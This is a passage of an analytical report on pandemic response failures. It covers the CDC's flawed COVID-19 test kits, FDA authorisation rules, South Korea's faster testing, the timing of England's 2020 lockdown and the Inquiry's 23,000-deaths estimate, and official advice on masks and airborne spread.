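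The FDA gave its conclusions about the failed test to The Washington Post (2020) in April. CDC scientists published theirs 20 months later in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), which examined what remained of the first kits.

| Investigator | Why water tested positive | Why the CDC shipped the kits anyway |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, April 2020 | Poor manufacturing practice; the design was sound | The CDC did not follow its own protocol |
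| HHS Office of the General Counsel, June 2020 | Probable contamination in Lindstrom's laboratory | Time pressure; shipment came before the final checks |
| CDC internal review, 2020 | Not settled | Poor document control and the wrong quality check |
| Lee and colleagues, December 2021 | Contamination of N1; a design flaw in N3 | Not examined in detail |
| HHS Office of Inspector General, October 2023 | Made no finding of its own | No procedures for making kits, little oversight, too few staff |

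The only direct contradiction concerns the design of N3. Lee and colleagues sequenced the DNA from water samples that had tested positive. For N1, about a third of the fragments matched the viral target but carried the same four altered letters as a synthetic fragment that the CDC had made at about the same time as the kits, which is very good evidence of contamination. They found no contaminant for N3. Instead, one end of the N3 probe could stick to one end of an N3 primer, and the enzyme then copied the pair and set off the glow without any virus.

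The same fault appeared in N3 ingredients from a commercial supplier, so the design was flawed, and the FDA was probably wrong to clear it. But the commercial ingredients gave false positives in only 0.5 to 2% of water samples, compared with 97% for the original kits. Some of those kits were 21 months old when the researchers tested them, and false positives became more common with age. Lee and colleagues suspect that storing the primers and probe together made the problem worse, but they do not know what determines the rate of false positives. Their evidence is better at explaining why N3 could fail than why it failed in so many laboratories within days of delivery.

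It is also uncertain where N1 became contaminated. Lee and colleagues blame Lindstrom's laboratory, which did the quality checks. Lindstrom blamed the manufacturing laboratory, according to a later ProPublica report. That laboratory's director, Jan Pohl, co-wrote Lee and colleagues' study. BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws* cites a deep clean of the manufacturing laboratory as a reason to suspect it.

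For pandemic preparedness, the failure of the quality checks matters more than which room the contamination came from. Contamination and flawed primers are ordinary hazards of making PCR tests, and quality checks exist to catch them. The Inspector General found about four versions of the quality procedure in use, because the CDC's laboratories kept their documents in two incompatible systems. Staff checked the first kits against one standard and described another in the application to the FDA. NPR's *Early CDC Coronavirus Test Came With Inconsistent Instructions* (2021) reports that the instructions sent to state laboratories differed from both and contained errors. The auditors wrote only that such weaknesses "may have contributed" to the failure. That seems too cautious, since the CDC's own review found that staff missed the fault because they used the wrong procedure.

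### The rules for other laboratories

Hospitals, universities and companies could have filled the gap, but they first needed an emergency use authorization (EUA), and many laboratories did not know they were allowed to apply for one. An EUA requires less evidence than normal approval. The FDA only has to find it reasonable to believe that a test may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Developers still had to show that their tests worked, preferably on samples from patients, but few could get these in February. Of the 226 developers who told the Inspector General they had looked for such material, 173 had found it at least somewhat challenging to get.

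On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests immediately. Five days later the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start testing once they had checked a test themselves and notified the agency, then apply for an emergency use authorization within 15 business days. It also let them check tests with fewer patient samples and more artificial ones, made by adding viral material to human specimens. The FDA extended the policy to commercial manufacturers on 16 March and let states oversee their own laboratories.

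Seven laboratories took up the offer in the first week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. So the old rule was not holding back many finished tests, although it had given laboratories little reason to prepare them. Samples were also scarce, and most developers could not get them easily until mid to late March. The FDA could probably have saved several weeks by making the same change when it authorised the CDC's kit on 4 February.

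The FDA defended its caution by arguing that false results can also help the disease spread, which was a reasonable concern. On 16 March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without any authorisation. By the end of April, 164 were on the market, and some were bad enough that the FDA had to step in again. The policy of 29 February carried less risk because it applied only to laboratories qualified for complex work and still required them to check their tests.

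### South Korea

South Korea and the United States confirmed their first cases on the same day, and both authorised their first test on 4 February. But South Korea chose a company's kit, and other companies followed.

The country had learned from a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, which infected 186 people there. No approved MERS test existed, and private laboratories lost time working out which research products they could safely use. Lee (2020) reports in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* that the government revised its infectious disease law the following year and more than doubled its budget for contagious diseases and quarantine. It also created its own emergency authorisation for tests and tried it out on Zika tests in 2016.

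*Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes how South Korea's disease control agency decided to bring in private laboratories when the country had four confirmed cases. On 28 January, the agency invited applications from manufacturers of test kits, and the next day it published its own test method so that they could copy it. The agency and an association of laboratory doctors compared each kit with that method. Meanwhile, laboratories received training and had to pass a proficiency test. On 7 February, 47 medical institutions began testing, and national capacity rose from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day.

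The CDC also published its method on 29 January, but its accompanying notice, *Lab Advisory* (2020), told laboratories that only the CDC could carry out diagnostic testing.

| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| Government publishes its test method | 29 January | 29 January |
| First emergency authorisation | 4 February, for a company's kit | 4 February, for the CDC's kit |
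| Other laboratories may start using their own or commercial tests | 7 February | 29 February |
| Daily tests per million people | About 385 (capacity, 7 February) | About 300 (tests done, 30 March) |

The last row divides South Korea's 20,000 tests a day by its population of 52 million. For the United States, it divides almost 100,000 tests a day, the figure given in *What Went Wrong With COVID-19 Testing?* (Brennan, 2020), by 330 million. Capacity is not the same as tests done, and Park and colleagues work for the agency they describe. But *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management* also puts South Korea's capacity above 15,000 a day in February, or about 290 per million. The United States therefore reached a similar rate at least a month later. By 8 May, South Korea had tested about 655,000 people, or 13 in every 1,000.

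South Korean officials assessed every test kit before anyone used it, so regulation there was in some ways stricter than in the United States after 29 February. South Korea had the advantage of several manufacturers to choose from and a procedure that everyone involved already knew. That procedure had taken about 60 days for Zika and took 10 for COVID-19. The country also benefited from making its own kits.

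### Would earlier tests have contained the epidemic?

Working tests in early February might not have stopped the American epidemic, though many accounts suggest they would have. Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all began testing in January, and by December 2020 each had recorded fewer than 2 deaths per 100,000 people, against 91 in the United States. The Washington Post, which made this comparison, added that experts hesitate to say how many lives early testing saved. Their caution is justified because these places also differed from the United States in how they traced contacts, quarantined people and controlled their borders.

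A test prevents infections only if it reaches an infected person early and that person then stays away from others. In a simple model,

R = R₀ × (1 − f × e)

where R₀ is the average number of people whom each infected person would infect without testing, f is the share of infected people whom health workers find, and e is the share of onward infections that isolating them prevents. The epidemic shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose that R₀ is 2.5. If health workers find 80% of infected people and prevent 80% of the infections that those people would have caused, R falls to 0.9 and the epidemic slowly dies out. If they find 30% and prevent half, R is about 2.1, and cases still double with every round of infection.

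The United States was probably much closer to the second case. Some infected people had no symptoms, and nobody would have tested them unless a contact tracer had found them first. Tracing takes staff, and American state and local health agencies had lost about 26,000 employees since 2009, according to ProPublica. South Korea combined testing with extensive tracing. After it found a case linked to a church in Daegu on 18 February, it set out to test about 9,000 church members, and it brought a large outbreak under control within weeks. England had a working test in March, but this was not enough because there was too little capacity behind it.

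The CDC might not have used many more tests even if more had been available. On 21 February, when seven state and local laboratories could run the test, the CDC believed that the country had all the testing it needed. Officials who expected a small outbreak among travellers would probably have tested travellers and missed most of the people who were catching the virus within the United States.

More plausibly, earlier testing would have given an earlier warning. A few hundred tests on patients with unexplained pneumonia in New York or Seattle could have shown in February that the virus was spreading. If governors had believed the results and acted on them sooner, they could have saved many lives even without containing the virus.

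### What was technical and what was not

The technical part of the delay was short. Scientists needed the genome to design a precise test, and the CDC was diagnosing patients about ten days after the genome's release. The shortage of patient samples was also partly technical, because a country with few known cases has few samples to share. However, the FDA could have accepted artificial samples sooner.

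The flaw in N3 delayed testing only because the CDC had no other test to offer and took 18 days to drop N3, which the test did not need. The delay was therefore a governance problem, although the flaw itself also looks technical. Private laboratories in South Korea were testing on 7 February, while American public health laboratories could not start in earnest until 28 February. Those three weeks are a fair estimate of how long the governance bottleneck delayed the public laboratories, and it delayed hospitals and companies for longer.

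Officials serving in February 2020 could not have recovered all of that time. South Korea's ten days depended on laws it had passed and working relationships it had built since 2015. The CDC had written a quality manual for its infectious disease laboratories in 2013 but set no deadline for following it, and its respiratory disease centre had given its laboratories until June 2023 to do so. The CDC told the Inspector General that the main obstacle was cost.

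## The timing of England's first lockdown

A lockdown requires no new technology. *Chapter 8* of a technical report for future British chief medical officers notes that governments have used non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) in almost all pandemics, starting with isolating the sick. Italy ordered a national lockdown on 9 March 2020 and Denmark announced the closure of its schools on 11 March, so the measure was available before the British government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March.

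The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its Module 2 report on 20 November 2025. The report covers political decisions by the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Hallett summed up their response as "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The report's best-known finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

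### From January to 23 March

Hallett called February 2020 a "lost month". The virus was clearly spreading around the world, but the Department of Health and Social Care gave misleading assurances, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. Many people also believed that the country was well prepared, and its second place in the GHS Index must have encouraged that belief. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too heavily on the UK government to lead.

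England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March. A week later the government told people with a fever or a persistent cough to isolate. It was still trying to slow the epidemic rather than stop it. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated, and that the plan risked overwhelming hospitals.

On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from others and asked whole households to quarantine if one member fell ill. It closed pubs, restaurants and most schools on 20 March, and announced the lockdown on 23 March. In the Inquiry's view, government scientists gave good advice very quickly, but ministers never clearly told them what the government was trying to achieve.

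Hallett's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* argues that by 23 March ministers had no choice but to impose a lockdown, and that their own earlier failures had put them in this position. The Inquiry does not think the lockdown itself was a mistake.

### An epidemic that nobody could count

Poor testing hid the size of the epidemic. Britain had a reliable test in January 2020, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, but nobody had coordinated the laboratories that could run it. By March there was too little capacity, and officials stopped widespread testing in the community. Policymakers then had little data on how fast the virus was spreading. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, covers this part of the response.

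Deaths are a poor substitute for tests because they come so late. If 1% of infected people die, about three weeks after infection, and infections double every four days, then one death on 5 March suggests about 100 infections in mid-February. Over three weeks, those 100 infections would have doubled just over five times, reaching nearly 4,000 by the day of the death, when Britain had confirmed little more than 100 cases.

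The testing shortage in early March was mostly a governance failure in organising laboratories. A test existed, and South Korea had already organised its laboratories to use one. To a minister at the time, the bottleneck looked technical, because nobody knew how many people had the virus. The shortage led to a second governance failure, the late decision to act, but it does not excuse the whole delay. Officials knew by 13 March that their estimates of infections had been far too low, and the lockdown came ten days later.

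### Where the 23,000 comes from

The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, at Imperial College London, simulated the epidemic separately in each of England's seven health service regions, with care homes as a distinct group. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and surveys of antibodies in blood donors, so it did not depend only on the poor testing data of March. They then reran it with different lockdown dates.

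| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The difference between the first two rows is 23,000 deaths, or 47% of the total. Given the uncertainty in the first row, the number of deaths avoided could be from about 10,000 to 33,000. The Inquiry's figure of 48% also draws on evidence from Neil Ferguson, one of the paper's senior researchers.

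The executive summary of the Module 2 report gave no such range and stated that modelling "has established" the reduction. Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, complained that the Inquiry was treating speculation as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* also objected to the wording in February 2026. Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but he stood by the finding on timing, which rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard, not on this model alone.

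The Inquiry described a scenario in which the country locked down on 16 March instead of 23 March, but Ferguson confirmed to the Office for Statistics Regulation that the model also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 figure is therefore the estimated effect of giving the voluntary advice on 9 March and ordering the lockdown on 16 March.

### What a week's delay should cost

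Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially. If they double every d days, then

infections after t days = infections at the start × 2^(t/d)

The doubling time depends on R₀, the number of people each case infects at first, and on g, the average number of days between one infection and the next:

d = g × ln 2 / ln R₀

Knock and colleagues estimated R₀ at 2.8. With a generation time of about six days, this gives a doubling time of 6 × ln 2 / ln 2.8, or about four days. Their simulation of a lockdown one week later gives a second estimate, assuming that it also delayed voluntary measures by a week. Deaths in that simulation rose from 48,600 to 132,800, a factor of 2.73, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.8 days. Infections in early March were therefore probably doubling every four to five days.

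If deaths were proportional to the number of infections at the start of lockdown, locking down a week earlier would have divided deaths by at least 2.73. That would leave about 17,800 deaths, a reduction of 63%. With a doubling time of four days, the reduction would be 70%. The reduction in the model is only 47%.

Care homes could explain much of the difference. They accounted for about 13,600 COVID-19 deaths by 1 August, or about 28% of the total, and infections among residents continued to rise after the lockdown began. Once the virus was inside a home, staff and residents could not avoid close contact. In the model, halving contact between residents and the general population made little difference to deaths in care homes, so an earlier lockdown may also have had less effect there. If it had prevented none of the care home deaths and divided the other 35,000 by 2.73, the total would have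 been about 26,400, close to the model's 25,600. The match is partly coincidence, since an earlier lockdown would surely have prevented some deaths in care homes. The simple estimate of 17,800 is also within the model's range, so the two do not really conflict.

A more common explanation is that the epidemic was already slowing in the week before the lockdown, because people were following the advice of 16 March. This applies to the Inquiry's description but doesn't explain the model's result, because the model moved the advice earlier too and so removed a week of unrestrained growth. If the advice had halved the growth rate, infections would have grown by a factor of 1.65 in that week, and by the simple arithmetic a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented 40% of the deaths instead of 63%. The figure of 23,000 is therefore probably too high for the scenario in the Inquiry's summary.

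### Had people already changed their behaviour?

Critics of lockdowns argue that frightened people stay at home without an order, and that models then count the effect of their caution as an effect of the law. The Imperial model is open to this objection because its estimates of spread, like those of Watson and colleagues, combine the effects of fear, advice and law.

Some evidence suggests that the lockdown order itself mattered. Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. R was 0.68 in mid-April. In the autumn, limiting gatherings to six people and then imposing regional restrictions slowed the virus in most places but did not bring R below 1. But colder weather and the reopening of schools also made the virus harder to control in the autumn.

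An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) calls the Inquiry's figure "simply not credible". It cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study in which countries that locked down earlier did not have lower excess deaths.

The 3% is an average effect of lockdowns across many places, while the 47% is the effect of moving every measure in one country, including the voluntary ones, to an earlier point in a fast-growing epidemic. Both could be roughly right if most of the benefit came from people reducing their contacts early, whether or not the law required it. The study of timing is a more direct challenge, but comparing countries by date can mislead because those with the worst early outbreaks had the most reason to act early.

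Comparing regions of England avoids some of that problem, because they all locked down on the same day. The epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of the country, so the lockdown came later in its course there. London had 96.3 deaths per 100,000 people in the first wave, compared with 86.4 nationally, even though its population was younger and less likely to live in care homes.

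That supports the case for acting early, but the gap between London and England as a whole is smaller than simple doubling would predict. Dividing each death rate by the share of infected people who died early in the wave (0.63% in London, 1.00% nationally) implies that about 15% of Londoners had caught the virus, against 9% of people in England. Two extra weeks of doubling every 4.8 days would have produced a sevenfold difference. Londoners may have become cautious sooner, or travellers may have carried the virus out of the city and helped other regions catch up. Simple doubling calculations therefore probably exaggerate how much difference a week made.

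### Were the deaths only postponed?

The estimate covers the period up to 1 July 2020. The Inquiry does not suggest that an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's overall pandemic toll of 227,000 deaths, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. People who avoided infection in April could still catch the virus in November.

Knock and colleagues accept that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave. They estimate that R was 0.88 during England's second lockdown, in November. Without immunity from the first wave, it would have been about 1.05 and infections would have kept growing slowly. A smaller first wave would have left less immunity, so the government would have needed to act earlier or more strictly in the autumn.

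Postponing infections could still have saved many lives, because treatment was improving. The share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% to 0.79% over the first wave. If everyone whom the earlier lockdown protected had caught the virus later in 2020, about 18,200 of them would have died at the lower fatality rate, instead of 23,000. On this estimate, the earlier lockdown would have saved 4,800 lives even if it had only delayed infections. People who remained uninfected until they could get a vaccine would have had a much lower risk of dying. But the number of lives saved could also have been below 4,800, since a larger winter wave might have overwhelmed hospitals.

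### Costs, and the chance of avoiding lockdown

Lockdowns interrupted children's education, harmed mental health and put people out of work. The Inquiry adds that the "Stay at Home" message may have discouraged sick people from seeking treatment. It found that none of the four governments had examined such harms seriously enough, or had a strategy for ending the lockdown when they imposed it.

These costs are a good reason to avoid lockdowns, but a poor reason to delay one that is going to happen anyway. Infections rise faster before a lockdown than they fall during it. With R at 2.8 before and 0.68 during, and the same interval between infections throughout,

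days of lockdown needed to undo one day of delay = ln 2.8 / −ln 0.68 ≈ 2.7

A week's delay therefore adds about 19 days to the time needed to bring infections down to any given level. The Imperial model's results do not include the time saved by acting earlier, because the model moved the start of the lockdown but not the end. In the same model, extending the lockdown by two weeks prevented 8,300 deaths by December, far fewer than the 23,000 prevented by starting one week sooner. A government willing to impose only a certain number of weeks of restrictions should impose them early.

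The Inquiry also suggests that England might not have needed a mandatory lockdown at all if the advisory measures had come sooner. That is possible, but the evidence is much weaker. To stop an epidemic with an R₀ of 2.8 from growing, people have to reduce transmission by 1 − 1/2.8, or 64%. The first lockdown reduced it by about 76%. Advice alone would have had to achieve most of that reduction and sustain it for months. The Inquiry's best example is Scotland in the autumn of 2020, where strict local measures came quickly and avoided another nationwide lockdown at that stage. However, many people were already used to distancing by then.

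Testing and tracing could have achieved part of the reduction while cases were few, as in South Korea, but England would have needed to organise its laboratories in January and February. By 16 March, an earlier lockdown required only a decision, while avoiding one also required a testing system that the government could not have built in a week.

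## Official advice on masks and airborne spread

By March 2020, ministers in England knew roughly what a lockdown would do. But the official advice on masks and ventilation was wrong, or far more confident than the evidence allowed, and health agencies took up to two years to correct it.

| Date | Advice |
|---|---|
| 29 February 2020 | The US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, tells the public to stop buying masks |
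| 28 March 2020 | WHO posts on social media that COVID-19 is not airborne |
| 3 April 2020 | The CDC advises Americans to wear cloth face coverings |
| 6 April 2020 | WHO repeats that it has no evidence that masks protect healthy people in the community |
| 5 June 2020 | WHO asks governments to encourage fabric masks where the virus is widespread and people cannot keep apart |
| 9 July 2020 | WHO accepts that it cannot rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms |
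| 5 October 2020 | The CDC states that airborne spread sometimes happens |
| 7 May 2021 | The CDC puts inhalation first in its list of routes |
| 23 December 2021 | WHO uses the word "airborne" on its public page about how the virus spreads |

### Droplets and aerosols

In the droplet view, an infected person coughs out drops of fluid that fall to the ground within a metre or two. The drops infect people by landing in their eyes, nose or mouth, or on surfaces they then touch. In the aerosol view, infected people also breathe out particles small enough to float, even when only talking, and others inhale them. Aerosols are thickest near their source, like cigarette smoke, so both views predict that most infections happen at close range. Evidence that the virus spread mainly between people in close contact therefore could not show which view was right, although doctors who saw this pattern took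 it as support for droplets.

Infection control manuals put the boundary at 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and treated anything larger as a droplet that soon falls. A standard formula gives the speed at which a small drop of water falls through still air:

v = ρgd² / 18μ

Here d is the drop's diameter, ρ the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the viscosity of air. Because the diameter is squared, how fast a drop falls depends strongly on its size. From a height of 1.5 metres, a drop of 100 micrometres reaches the floor in about 5 seconds, one of 20 micrometres in 2 minutes, and one of 5 micrometres in 33 minutes. Drops also dry out and shrink as they fall, and draughts carry them further. A sensible boundary is therefore nearer 100 micrometres, about where the American engineer William Wells put it in the 1930s.

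The smaller number probably came from research on tuberculosis, which infects people deep in the lungs, where only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres easily reach. Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, traced how later writers confused the size of particles that reach the deep lung with the size of those that float in air. Beggs (2024) also described the history of this misconception in *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission*, written for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

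The two views lead to different precautions:

| | If droplets dominate | If aerosols dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | One or two metres is enough | Distance helps, but not for hours in a shared room |
| Ventilation | Makes little difference | Among the most useful measures |
| Mask | A loose surgical mask stops most drops | A tight-fitting respirator (N95, FFP2 or FFP3) works better, because air leaks around a loose mask |

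A choir practice in Washington State on 10 March 2020 shows how much ventilation could matter. One of the 61 people there had symptoms, and 52 of the other 60 became confirmed or probable cases. Engineers estimate the risk in a shared room using the Wells–Riley model:

P = 1 − e^(−k/Q)

P is each person's chance of infection, Q is the supply of fresh air, and k combines the infectious person's output, the others' breathing rate and the time they spend together. With 52 of 60 infected, P is 87% and k/Q is about 2. Doubling the fresh air would have lowered P to 63%, or 38 infections, and quadrupling it to 40%, or 24 infections. These estimates are rough because they assume that the air was evenly mixed and that everyone infected caught the virus from it. Under the droplet view, opening the windows would have prevented almost no infections.

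### Why the advice was wrong

Some evidence was missing in February 2020. Nobody had tested masks against this virus, and if only people with a cough could spread it, everyone else had little reason to wear one. When the CDC changed its advice in April, it cited new evidence of spread by people without symptoms. But by 20 February, officials in Japan had found 634 infections on the cruise ship Diamond Princess, about half of them in people who had no symptoms when tested. Some of these people fell ill later, but they too had carried the virus unnoticed.

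WHO did not need to wait until June to change its advice on masks. *Physical distancing, face masks, and eye protection to prevent person-to-person transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19* (Chu, Akl and colleagues, 2020), a review WHO had commissioned, appeared four days before the new advice and found fewer infections among people who wore masks. Most of the studies it compared concerned SARS and MERS. The evidence was weak, but much of it was years old, so WHO could have asked for the review before the pandemic.

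The shortage of masks also shaped the message. Adams wrote that masks were "NOT effective" for the general public, and in the same post that hospitals needed them. The two claims are compatible, since a mask may do more good at a patient's bedside than in a supermarket, but many readers thought they contradicted each other. Anthony Fauci, the best-known scientist in the US government's response, said on television on 8 March that there was no reason for people to walk around in masks. In June he explained that officials had been worried about supplies. He may have both doubted the value of masks in March and wanted to keep them for hospitals, so his explanation does not prove that he thought then that they worked.

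The mask shortage was real, but governments could manage it without playing down masks. Taiwan began rationing them on 6 February and expanded production. American officials could have asked people to leave medical masks to hospitals and cover their faces with cloth, as the CDC went on to recommend in April.

Advice on ventilation was slow mainly because of a mistaken belief that the virus spread mostly through droplets. A shortage of masks cannot explain the delay, because opening a window uses no scarce equipment. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an appeal by Morawska and Milton, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, which asked health agencies to take aerosols seriously. Many of WHO's advisers came from hospital infection control, where the droplet view was standard. They wanted strong proof of airborne spread before changing the advice, although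 nobody had produced equally strong proof of droplet spread.

### What the mask trials found

The largest trial took place in Bangladesh between November 2020 and April 2021. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 600 villages, with 342,183 adults, into two groups. In one group, staff handed out free masks and encouraged people to wear them for eight weeks. In those villages, 42.3% of people wore a mask properly, compared with 13.3% in the others.

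The researchers counted people who reported symptoms and then had a positive antibody test, and found 9% fewer in the villages with masks (95% confidence interval 0% to 18%). In the villages that received surgical masks, the reduction among people aged 60 and over was 35%. The result for cloth masks was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022) objected in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial in Bangladesh* that the two groups had almost the same number of cases: 1,086 with masks and 1,106 without. The rates differ because the mask villages had more adults in the trial:

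1,086 / 178,322 = 0.61%

1,106 / 163,861 = 0.67%

The staff who enrolled households knew which villages were getting masks. If they tried harder in those villages and signed up people who were less likely to report illness, this could have produced much of the difference. This is a serious weakness, but it does not show that the masks had no effect.

In Denmark, Bundgaard and colleagues (2020) gave surgical masks to about half of 6,000 adults at a time when few people there wore them. After a month, 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the others had caught the virus. The confidence interval ran from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, so it was too small to find a modest benefit. It also measured only whether a mask protects its wearer, not whether an infected person's mask protects others, which was the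 CDC's main reason for recommending cloth masks.

In January 2023 Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, updated its review *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*. Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023) pooled randomised trials of masks in the community and concluded that masks probably make little or no difference. The risk of illness with symptoms like those of influenza or COVID-19 was 0.95 times as high with masks as without (0.84 to 1.09, from nine trials). For laboratory-confirmed infections, it was 1.01 times as high (0.72 to 1.42, from six trials). The Bangladesh trial contributed to the first figure but not the second, and most of the other trials predated COVID-19.

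Tom Jefferson, who also criticised the Inquiry's estimate of 23,000 deaths, told an interviewer that there was no evidence that masks make any difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, replied in March 2023 that the results were inconclusive and that reading them as proof that masks don't work was misleading. Her reading is the better one, because an interval from 0.72 to 1.42 is compatible with a 28% reduction in infections, which would be a worthwhile benefit from something so cheap.

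Much of the disagreement comes from treating two different questions as one. These trials measure the effect of giving people masks or advising them to wear one, and many people do not follow the advice. As a rough approximation,

reduction in infections ≈ protection while masked × increase in the share of people wearing masks

If universal mask-wearing prevented 30% of infections, a campaign that raised mask use by 29 percentage points, as in Bangladesh, would prevent about 9% (0.30 × 0.29). A government deciding whether to run a campaign needs the 9% figure, but the 30% figure is more relevant to a person deciding whether to wear a mask on a train. The trials are good evidence against a very large benefit from mask campaigns. They don't support the February 2020 claim that masks were useless to the public, or the confidence behind some later mandates.

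### Infection control in British hospitals

The dispute over aerosols mattered most in hospitals, where staff spent whole shifts close to infected patients. In its Module 3 report on health care, published on 19 March 2026, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the first guidance on infection control was flawed because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider airborne spread (*Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*). Protective equipment was also scarce early on, and some staff had inadequate equipment (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *We coped, but only just*, 2026).

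A committee called the Infection Prevention and Control Cell drafted the guidance for all four UK nations. The guidance reserved respirators mainly for "aerosol-generating procedures", such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe. For most other care, staff wore surgical masks. This division makes sense only if patients produce few aerosols by breathing, talking and coughing.

The committee had several chances to change its guidance. Barry Jones, who chaired the campaign group COVID-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA), told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that government modellers had warned on 14 April 2020 that aerosol spread was likely and that the size boundary should be 100 micrometres, not 5. According to CATA (2026), an independent panel on aerosol-generating procedures later found no reason to change the guidance, even though by late 2020 the government's own public information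 films showed aerosols spreading indoors.

On 22 December 2020, just after the discovery of the Alpha variant, a doctor from Public Health England advised the committee to move to FFP3 respirators as a precaution while it waited for better evidence. The committee declined, and the advice changed only in January 2022, according to BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told*. The worst of the equipment shortage had passed by that December meeting, so supply explains this refusal less convincingly than it explains the rules of the previous spring.

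The Inquiry did not fully side with the campaigners. It found no conclusive evidence for giving FFP3 respirators to health workers, which disappointed the British Medical Association, the doctors' union (Tonkin, 2026, *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*). CATA replied that hospitals already use FFP3 against other airborne infections, in a statement published by the British Occupational Hygiene Society (*COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*).

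Respirators filter better than surgical masks in a laboratory, but it is harder to show that they prevent more infections at work, because staff also catch the virus at home and take their masks off to eat. In a trial of 1,009 health workers in four countries, Loeb and colleagues (2022) found that 10.5% of those given surgical masks and 9.3% of those given N95 respirators caught COVID-19. The confidence interval ran from 23% less risk with surgical masks to 69% more, so the trial could easily have missed an important benefit from respirators. The Inquiry's caution about the evidence is fair, but it also recommends taking precautions against every plausible route of transmission until evidence rules that route out. By that standard, staff should have had respirators whenever supplies allowed.

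### Did changing the advice damage trust?

The evidence that the reversal on masks immediately reduced public trust in American health agencies is poor, although many people believe the reversal damaged that trust. In CDC surveys taken within days of the new advice, about 62% of adults who had left home in the previous week reported wearing a face covering, and by mid-May 76% did. Pew Research Center polls found that 86% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in January 2019. The figure was 87% in late April 2020, three weeks after the reversal, and 84% in November.

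The larger fall, to 73% by October 2023, came later and was mostly among Republicans. By then Americans had also argued about school closures, vaccines and mandates, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to masks. Changes in advice may still have contributed. When SteelFisher and colleagues surveyed 4,208 American adults in February 2022, those with less trust in health agencies mainly complained that recommendations were inconsistent and politically influenced. But people don't always report their own reasons reliably, and someone who already distrusts the CDC will readily remember its mistakes.

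In an experiment, Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities, while vague reassurance reduced both. If the same holds for masks, the April reversal would have done less damage had officials admitted in February that the evidence was uncertain and supplies were short. That matters because countries with more trust had fewer infections, though trust may not have been the cause.

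### Knowledge in the wrong field

This case does not fit neatly into either the technical or the governance category. Engineers and aerosol scientists knew how long a 20-micrometre drop stays in the air, but the committee members who wrote the advice mostly came from other fields and trusted their manuals. To them, the problem would have looked technical, because they believed there was no evidence of airborne spread.

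The best reason to call the official advice mainly a governance failure is that others did better with the same science. By March 2020, Japan's experts were warning the public about closed spaces, crowded places and close contact, which accounted for spread through shared air. But the usual remedies for weak governance, such as a faster or more powerful committee, would not have helped much, because the same members would have enforced the same wrong advice more efficiently.

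The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommends that the body drafting infection control guidance include experts in how viruses spread as well as clinicians, and that it explain the reasons for its precautions. In April 2026, CATA complained that the national infection control manuals still relied on the droplet view for most care. The government responded to the Inquiry's report on 14 September 2026.

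## How the RECOVERY trial found a treatment

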